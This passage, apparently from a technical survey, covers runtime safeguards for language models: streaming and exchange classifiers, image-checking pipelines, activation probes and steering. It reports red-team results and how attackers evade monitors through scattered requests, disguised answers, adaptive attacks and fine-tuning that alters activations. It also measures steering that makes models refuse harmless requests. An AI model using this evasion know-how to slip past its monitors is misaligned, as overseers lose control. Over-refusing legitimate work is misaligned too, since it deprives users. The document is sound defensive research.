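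Anthropic's first system used both an input filter and an output classifier, and each made up for some of the other's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues trained the input filter to block requests that set up a code or asked for a disguised answer, because the output classifier might not recognize the result as harmful. Later tests found two gaps. Some attackers got a harmful request past the input filter by scattering it through harmless-looking text. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who had read the prompt could understand it.

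A model reasons less well when it also has to process an attacker's disguise, so the attacker gets worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

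### When the flag comes late

Because most chat services stream their answers, an output classifier has to work on unfinished text.

Sharma and colleagues gave their output classifier an extra component that produces a score after every token. Suppose that an example has $T$ tokens and a label $y$, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If $p_t$ is the score after token $t$, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

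$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\right]$$

The classifier is trained to make its score at every position agree with the label of the complete answer, so the score after 40 tokens is a forecast of how the answer will turn out. A further term in the training loss keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text.

The service stops the stream as soon as a score crosses the threshold, and it doesn't restart if later scores are lower. The decision to stop therefore depends on the highest score so far, $\max_{\tau \le t} p_\tau$, which never falls. Longer answers have more chances to set off a false alarm. If a classifier checked each harmless answer in ten batches, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, it would cut off about 1% of such answers.

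Labels for complete answers also don't show where the harm begins. Two answers could open with the same paragraph about what a login server does, after which one explains how to secure it and the other how to break in. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using whole-answer labels to work out targets for individual tokens during training. Measuring how late a flag comes is also difficult. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which tests another forecasting classifier, uses a benchmark that marks the sentence where harm begins but not the exact token.

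How much the user has read when a classifier flags the output depends on how the service releases text. Suppose the service checks every 50 tokens but sends each token out immediately. If the harm begins ten tokens into a batch, the next 40 tokens reach the screen before the check starts, and more follow while it runs. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by holding each sentence in a buffer, checking it while the model writes the next, and releasing it only after it passes. The user sees the text a little later as a result.

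Checking every token before release would shorten the delay further. *SentGuard* argues against this, claiming that sentence fragments give unstable verdicts and frequent false positives. Wei and colleagues do check every token and report accuracy that matches or beats that of the best existing safeguards. The disagreement may arise because their system uses several of the model's internal layers, which give it more information than a fragment of text would.

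No buffer prevents harm that builds up gradually. Ten sentences can each pass the classifier but together form a usable plan, and the user already has the first nine by the time the tenth makes this obvious.

Even a small amount of text released after a classifier flags an answer can matter a great deal. During Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, in which it paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which is around a hundred words of English or a short script.

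For the coding assistant, the tool call is the safest place to wait for the classifier. The software can hold a complete command until the classifier has checked it, and a half-second delay doesn't matter because nobody is reading along. The software can also hold code that the assistant writes to a file. Streaming matters mainly for conversation, which also does less damage than a command that runs automatically.

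### Reading the prompt and the answer together

An exchange classifier is meant to catch what a filter that reads only the prompt and a classifier that reads only the answer can miss. It first classifies the prompt alone, then classifies the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time using the whole conversation so far. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training method for this, because their existing input filter worked well when they gave it the answer too. The classifier stores its computation on the prompt instead of repeating it for every batch, which keeps the total computation manageable.

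One study compared a classifier that reads the whole exchange with separate input and output classifiers by paying people to attack both systems. Participants looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got an answer that scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

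| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model under protection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
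| Computing cost of the safeguards | 100% | 150% |

The raw counts, 13 against 2, exaggerate the difference because the exchange classifier faced only a third as many queries. It had slightly less than half as many vulnerabilities per query. With counts this small, the difference could also be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. A later exchange classifier, arranged as a cascade to reduce computation, had five in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the first exchange classifier. That makes luck a less likely explanation, though the later system also used newer models.

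Besides differing in what they read, the two systems protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unimportant because earlier work had shown that the strength of the classifier matters most. But Opus 4 might have been better at refusing, which would make the exchange classifier look better than it is, or better at following an attacker's complicated instructions, which would make it look worse.

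The size of the classifiers is a more serious difference. The older system used a model derived from Claude Haiku 3.5 to read prompts and a smaller one to read answers. The exchange classifier used a Haiku-sized model for both, which is why it used 50% more compute. So some of the improvement may have come from using a more capable model to read the answers rather than from the added context. Running a Haiku-sized classifier on the answers alone would have separated the two effects, but the comparison didn't include that test.

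Even so, there is good reason to expect context to help. A disguise that depends on the prompt stops working once the classifier can read the prompt, and a request split into pieces often becomes recognisable when the model starts to assemble them. The exchange classifier also refused less real traffic than the older system, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from flagging more overall.

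A classifier that reads both sides of the coding assistant's exchanges could catch more than disguised requests. If the administrator asks for a summary of a web page and the assistant then tries to email her private files to a stranger, the mismatch between request and action is a strong sign of planted instructions. A classifier trained on weapons questions might not detect this, so the developers would have to add the hazard to the constitution and generate examples of it.

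Some context still lies outside the exchange, such as the administrator's authorisation. An exchange classifier also can't detect an attack split across several accounts, each of which requests one harmless-looking part.

### Inspecting a finished image

An image service can generate the whole image and check it before sending it to the user, because a partial image is of little use.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a pipeline in which classifiers check the request before it reaches the image model. A separate model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks all the text and images that go into the image model, as well as the finished image.

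OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and ran them through the pipeline. Another model judged each resulting image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating images each layer would have caught on its own. It ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before producing an image.

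| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Caught by neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

As expected, the image layer caught more than the prompt layer in both modes, since it checks the image itself rather than predicting it from the prompt. The prompt layer was still worth having, because in standard mode it caught 60 violating images that the image layer missed, reducing the number that got through from 87 to 27.

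The results in thinking mode support an earlier concern about refusal training. In this mode, the model often turned a harmful request into a safe picture, so the share of images that were violations fell to less than a third of that in standard mode. But the combined miss rate of the two layers more than tripled, most likely because the model had handled the obvious cases itself and left the layers with the difficult ones. Violations that neither layer caught made up 0.84% of all images in thinking mode, compared with 0.87% in standard mode. A team that assumed the miss rate measured in standard mode also applied in thinking mode would have expected about a third as many violations to get through as actually did.

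A model graded the images, so the table omits any violating image that the grader failed to recognise. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for either layer, and a filter can catch almost anything if it blocks enough harmless images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a similar pipeline with an added check that reads an uploaded picture and the editing request together. Like the exchange classifier, this check can catch harmful combinations of parts that look ordinary separately. On a set of adversarial prompts, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of the results from the main version of the new model. Unsafe images got through in 1.09% of cases, against 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. The card reports a single blocking figure for all the layers, so an outside reader can't tell whether the prompt check has improved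 or the image check is making up for a weaker prompt check.

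## Monitors that read the model's internal activations

An activation monitor, or probe, uses the activations from one or more of a model's layers to compute a harm score at each token. It reuses the processing the model already does to interpret a request, which a separate text classifier such as HaloGuard has to repeat. Google runs probes on Gemini to detect cyber misuse, and Anthropic put one in front of the larger classifier that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

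### A weighted sum

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the activations at one token, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The total inside the brackets is the raw score.

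This example uses three activations, though a real layer has thousands. The probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and its constant is −1. If the activations at the end of the administrator's request are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the raw score is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = −1.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.23. A request to break into a stranger's server might produce activations of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which give a raw score of 1.3 and a final score of 0.79. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the second request.

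To find the probe's weights, developers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and fit the weights so that the scores match the labels. This doesn't change the model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the score. In the example, adding 1 to the first activation and 2 to the second doesn't change the score, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

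### Why it costs so little

The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

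A probe slows a live service by more than its arithmetic alone would, because the software also has to move activations and wait for scores. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this for a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. Their service held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss in output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. Sharing a processor seems better unless one extra processor can serve several copies of the model.

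An operator can also avoid the wait by scoring activations in the background. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that supports both inline and background probes. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token, while a background probe adds no delay but may flag text after the user has seen it.

Access limits the use of these monitors more than cost does, because only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A company that uses the model through an API can add its own input filter and output classifier but can't add a probe.

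### From token scores to one verdict

A probe scores every token, but the service needs one decision about the whole prompt. Averaging the raw scores is the obvious method, but it can miss harmful text in a long prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless tokens score −3, and the service flags any prompt whose average is above 0. A 400-token prompt with 200 harmful tokens averages 0.5, so the service flags it. If the same 200 tokens are in a 100,000-token prompt, the average is −2.986, almost the same as the −3 of a completely harmless prompt, so the service doesn't flag it. A coding assistant often receives prompts of that length because it routinely takes in whole source files.

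Taking the highest token score solves this problem but causes false alarms. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, independently of the others. A 500-token prompt then has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and a 100,000-token prompt has a 63% chance.

Three other methods try to do better than both:

- **Moving average.** At each token, the probe mixes the new score $s_t$ with the previous average, $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$, and the verdict uses the highest $m_t$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the last three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight, so one accident can still decide the outcome. A stray score of 8 among scores of −3 gives 2.5, a false alarm.
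- **Maximum over rolling windows.** The probe averages every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The same stray score now gives (8 − 27)/10 = −1.9, which is no alarm, while any ten tokens from the harmful passage still average 4.
- **Attention.** The probe learns how much weight each token deserves as well as how harmful it is:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}\,(v\cdot x_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}}$$

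In this formula, $x_j$ is all the activations at token $j$, the weights $v$ produce the token's score, and the weights $q$ determine its influence. Attention delays dilution as the prompt grows but does not prevent it. Suppose training has given each harmful token 148 times the influence of a harmless one. In the 400-token prompt, the harmful tokens carry 99% of the total influence, and the verdict is close to 4. In the 100,000-token prompt, there are 499 harmless tokens for every harmful one, so the harmful passage carries only 23% of the influence and the verdict falls to −1.4.

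### The Gemini experiments

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared these methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained their probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The probes used activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and classified only the user's input. For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They set thresholds with a formula that penalised false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily.

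The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. They surrounded ordinary coding requests with public code to make harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, and built long attacks in a similar way. They also had another model disguise short attacks, and used an automatic grader to check that the disguised versions still drew harmful answers.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
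|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Rolling windows with attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
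| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The methods perform about the same on short attacks, so testing only short prompts would not have revealed that the first two are nearly useless on long attacks. The two that rely most on a maximum caught almost every long attack, but they would also have blocked 14% and 44% of long harmless coding prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Judging by the percentages, the test probably contained only 231 long attacks, so 3.0% would be seven misses. That is too few to distinguish the selected probe from its closest alternatives, and the researchers report no significant difference among their best designs. The gap between 3.0% and 87.9% is far too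 large to be due to chance.

The selected probe missed 42.5% of disguised attacks. A better way of combining token scores helps a probe catch a harmful passage whose score would otherwise be diluted in a long input, but it doesn't help when every token scores low because the passage doesn't resemble the training examples. The two probes that missed the fewest disguised attacks did so mostly by flagging more of everything, including 70% and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed half as many disguised attacks as the selected probe but costs over 10,000 times as much to run.

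The attention probe did well once its training included long prompts, so its failure came from the training data as much as from the formula. But training then cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. At 5,000 two-byte activations per token, a million-token prompt takes up 10 gigabytes. A large provider could probably afford this for one final probe, but the cost is a bigger obstacle to searching for a good design, which in this study involved 100 versions of each candidate and an automated search through about 2,500 more.

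### Labels that cover too much

Probes trained on labels for whole exchanges have the same problem as streaming output classifiers trained that way. When an exchange is labelled harmful, training penalises the probe for giving a low score to its harmless opening.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They replaced each raw score with the average over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't decide the outcome. They then weighted each position's share of the training loss:

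$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $y$ is the label, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a mismatch between the two. The parameter $\tau$, which was kept at 1, controls how much extra weight high scores get.

Suppose a harmful exchange has a harmless first half that scores −3 and a second half that scores 2. The penalty is 3.05 for each token in the first half and 0.13 for each in the second. With equal weights, the first half accounts for 96% of the loss, so training mostly raises its scores. With the new weights, a token in the second half counts 148 times as much as one in the first, and the first half's share of the loss falls to 14%. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring tokens, the ones that would cause a false alarm. This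 suits a service that stops the stream at the first flag.

Each change reduced successful attacks on its own, and using both reduced them most. Averaging over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the developers switch to a moving average, which needs only one stored number.

Alfano and colleagues address the same problem by labelling smaller pieces. A language model splits each training conversation into chunks, such as a single request or a tool call with the reasoning that led to it, and labels each chunk. Their probe is a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so it can use that context to classify a command.

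The same network was trained with chunk labels and with one label per conversation to isolate the effect of the labels. Its accuracy was scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. The network scored 0.863 with chunk labels and 0.614 with conversation labels at picking out harmful chunks of the assistant's output. Conversation labels did slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The right labels therefore depend on what the service does with a flag. Conversation labels are good enough for choosing accounts to review, but a service needs chunk labels to stop one dangerous command and let the rest of the work continue.

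The finished probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless conversations, and 65.0% when the limit was 1%. The 5% threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 real coding sessions, so it may be tolerable in practice. However, in 28% of harmful conversations the first flag came after the first harmful chunk, and if that chunk was a command, it may already have run. Another 6% of harmful conversations were never flagged.

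### Which layers and which tokens

Cunningham's team also varied how many layers the probe could use. It let through the fewest attacks, about 1.4%, when it used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The test used about 7,000 attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all from attackers whose work wasn't used in training. The researchers truncated the exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform on the very long prompts that defeated some of the Gemini designs. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

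Using one layer is easier than using every layer because a team can record that layer's activations once, store them on disk and train many monitor designs on them, as the Gemini researchers did. Storing every layer's activations takes dozens of times more space, and Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training.

The best single layer is hard to predict. Alfano's team compared three layers and chose block 26. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used the training data to choose the layer, and for one 14-billion-parameter model the choice varied between layers 27 and 45 depending on which prompts the training set left out. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only the final layer of an eight-billion-parameter model and reported F1 scores of 99% on one benchmark and 83% on another. Without results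 for other layers, readers cannot tell whether the choice of layer contributed to the lower score.

The choice of token matters because the activations at each token reflect only the text up to that point. A probe on the first line of a prompt can't take account of a request on the last line. Researchers therefore often use the final token or, like Tsatsos, average the last few. However, *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo changes the activations sharply at the misspelt token, and that the effect fades over the tokens that follow. A typo in the last word could therefore affect the probe's verdict even if the same typo in the first line would not. To address this, the paper proposes taking the reading after the end of the user's text, in a side branch of the computation that the user never sees.

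### When the model changes

An input filter keeps working when the provider updates the main model because the prompts stay the same, but a probe depends on the model's activations, which the update changes.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how probes behave across 16 updates of publicly available models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in the new model without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with ten million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 1.5 million false flags instead of 100,000.

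AUC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, did not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, and so does AUC, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the average and flags 15% of harmless prompts.

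Tsatsos also found that further training tends to preserve the ranking. It rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the old probes never fell by more than 0.015. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probes' weights, so it couldn't affect their scores. However, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examined compressed and fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning often damaged the ranking.

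Repairing the threshold takes little work. The provider runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and adjusts the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. In all nine comparisons in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the false positive rate back to its target. But this repair leaves the miss rate unknown, and it works only if the stored prompts are actually harmless. With 1,000 stored prompts, the ten highest scores determine where a 1% threshold falls. When the researchers contaminated 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

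An attacker who controls the update itself can do subtler damage. In some simulations, detection of one category of harm dropped, and the checks that need no new labels missed the drop, but a set of labelled harmful prompts revealed it. So the provider needs to rerun both harmless and harmful examples each time the model changes, and to protect both sets from tampering.

### What a probe detects

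A probe learns whatever in the activations correlates with its training labels. That could be the model's own representation of danger, an alarming tone, or a typical choice of words. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes early research on truthfulness in which probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones failed on simple negations. This suggests that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

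Tsatsos trained probes on a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a computer process and killing a person. The probes ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, when tested on kinds of prompt absent from their training. A simple classifier that used only the text did so 73% of the time. On prompts from another source, the rate was 67% to 84% for the probes and 64% for the text classifier. The probes flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, which network administrators make routinely.

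Those probes were trained on only 450 prompts. Reflection AI trained its probe on over a million labelled chunks, and it did better, though not as well as separate language models on short, isolated requests. At the 5% threshold, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful security requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. The three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested as classifiers caught 75% to 77% of harmful requests and flagged 2.3% to 3.3% of harmless ones.

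If a probe has learned only a correlate of harm, an attacker can evade it by making a harmful request look unlike the training examples. Tests with old attacks therefore overstate how well the probe works. Alfano's team replayed attacks that had beaten Beam's other safeguards, and estimated that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had never had to get past the probe, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Customers who can fine-tune a model may have another way to evade monitors. Shire and Kim cite research in which a fine-tuned model learned to alter its activations so that monitors missed more.

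Better training could help a probe distinguish harm from features that merely correlate with it. But neither a probe nor a text classifier can detect the sender's intent, because the same text in the same context produces the same activations whoever sends it.

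## Steering the model while it generates

Sampling-time steering changes the model's answer by altering either the next-token probabilities or the activations, which a probe only reads. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator can switch steering on or off, or adjust its strength, without retraining.

### Adding a direction

The simplest method adds the same vector to the activations at every token:

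$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour, and $\alpha$ is the strength. To find $v$, developers typically run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and on prompts that suppress it, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The behaviour is often refusal, in which case pushing the activations along $v$ makes the model more likely to decline.

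In the previous section's example, the administrator's request had activations of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The request's projection, meaning how far its activations extend in that direction, is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9. Adding the refusal direction with a strength of 4 changes the activations to 2.7, 4.1 and 0.2 and raises the projection by 4, to 4.9. The request to break into a stranger's server has activations of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its projection rises from 1.04 to 5.04. Because both projections rise by the same amount, steering that makes the model refuse the attacker may well make it refuse the administrator too.

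The push also changes the scores of any probe that reads the steered activations. The probe in that example had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, so every raw score rises by 4 × (2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8) = 1.6. The administrator's final score goes from 0.23 to 0.60, and the probe now flags her. A service that uses both controls has to read the activations before steering them or choose a new threshold for the probe.

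### Acting only when a condition is met

Conditional steering tries to leave harmless text alone. One method, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds the refusal direction only when a prompt's activations match a chosen pattern, so a probe-like test triggers the push. Other methods decide at each token. Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), keeps the projection from falling below a bound $\tau$:

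$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

The term $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the projection. If it is at or above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes; otherwise, the formula raises it to $\tau$. Despite its name, capping sets a floor here, because $v$ points towards the behaviour the developers want.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. Both steer a token only if its projection is below a boundary. One moves the projection to a fixed target, and the other reflects it to the same distance above the boundary. The table shows the result of each method for three tokens with projections of 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5.

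| Method | Token at 1.0 | Token at 1.9 | Token at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount, 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Cap at 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Move to 3 if below 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Reflect across 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Only the fixed addition changes the third token, which needed no correction. Capping and reflection correct small deviations by small amounts, whereas the fixed target moves the second token a long way even though it is just short of the boundary.

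### Reweighting the next token

Guided decoding leaves the activations alone and changes the probabilities from which the service draws each token. It needs a safety score $V_i$ for each candidate token, such as an estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues with that token. A common rule multiplies each original probability $p_i$ by a factor that grows with the score:

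$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\lambda V_j}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and safety scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. With $\lambda = 3$, the probabilities become about 24%, 53% and 23%. The service will pick the risky token less often, but still about a quarter of the time.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a hard threshold instead. Their method removes every token whose score is below a value $c$ and rescales the rest. With $c = 0.5$, the first token disappears and the others rise to 73% and 27%. If every candidate passes, the probabilities don't change. In the paper's experiments, the method gave a better balance of safety, helpfulness and similarity to the unsteered model than earlier methods.

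The threshold also limits unnecessary interventions. If a prompt would get a safe answer with probability $p$ without steering, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a prompt with $p = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.5 changes at most 1% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.9 at most 9%. At 0.99 the bound reaches 100%, so an operator who wants every partial answer to have a 99% chance of ending safely gets no useful limit on needless changes for that prompt. The bound also assumes perfect safety scores. With estimated scores, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by testing it on a separate set of safe answers.

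Another way to set the strength is to start from a limit on average harmfulness. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score each answer as its helpfulness minus the strength $\lambda$ times its harmfulness. In the idealized version of their method, average harmfulness never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the value that meets the limit.

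This comes closer to a validated limit than most work on steering, but it has two weaknesses. First, the calibration applies directly only when the service generates several complete answers and picks the best-scoring one, which takes more computing power and rules out ordinary streaming. When the service reweights individual tokens instead, the same $\lambda$ is only a reasonable guess, because an exact calculation would have to consider every possible continuation. Second, the budget limits average harm, so some individual answers could still be far more harmful than the average.

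### Capping along the assistant axis

To study what happens inside a model when it stops behaving like an assistant, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, from analysts to ghosts, and recorded their activations. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for ordinary answers and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. Models moved away from the assistant end in emotional conversations and in discussions of their own nature, and they were more likely to give harmful answers when far from that end.

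The researchers then capped two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They set the bound at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded projections, roughly the average for ordinary assistant answers. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 attacks that told the model to play a harmful character, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

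That is a large reduction for a method that needs no retraining, but many attacks would still get through. Between 65% and 89% of these attacks succeeded on the three original models, and a 60% cut would bring that down to between 26% and 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the bound by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the result probably overstates the method's effectiveness somewhat.

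Capping may help less with the coding assistant. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, coding requests kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. An attacker who phrases a break-in as routine maintenance would not push the model out of its usual character, so the cap would seldom take effect.

Herbster and colleagues tested steering on a problem closer to the accidental deletion of customer data. In their scenarios, an assistant has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and has standing instructions to deflect questions about it. Both fixed and conditional steering made Llama 3.3 70B much more honest, and the result held for Qwen3.6-27B.

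The methods had different side effects. Fixed steering lowered Llama's scores on all three capability tests even at its best setting, and it made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. Reflection did the least damage. The fixed-target method reduced Llama's capability when steering for honesty, because activations on ordinary prompts fell near or below the boundary and triggered unnecessary corrections. The selectivity of conditional steering therefore depends on how well its condition separates ordinary prompts from those that need correction.

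### What harmless requests lose

Capability tests can miss the damage that matters most to the administrator. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests that each of several open models had answered in usable detail. For each request, another model wrote 19 variants with the same harmful purpose and ten harmless requests with the same structure or alarming words. The researchers then steered four small models towards refusal. The table gives refusal rates for two of them, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

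| Steering | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless refused | Llama 8B: MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless refused | Gemma 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 2.9% | 68.3% | 18.2% | 1.2% | 58.4% |
| On every prompt | 88.4% | 52.2% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 71.6% | 41.2% |
| Conditional (CAST) | 81.5% | 29.2% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Strength adapts to apparent harm (AdaSteer) | 88.5% | 34.7% | 62.5% | 87.6% | 13.3% | 54.4% |

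Steering every prompt made Gemma refuse 87% of the harmful requests and 72% of the harmless ones. CAST did less damage, but on Llama it still raised refusals of harmless requests tenfold while the MMLU score fell by less than a tenth of a point. An operator who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the steering had no side effects.

These harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so refusal rates on everyday traffic would be much lower. But a network administrator makes requests like these all day. The capping results also have a gap here, because none of Lu and colleagues' four capability tests targets harmless requests that sound dangerous.

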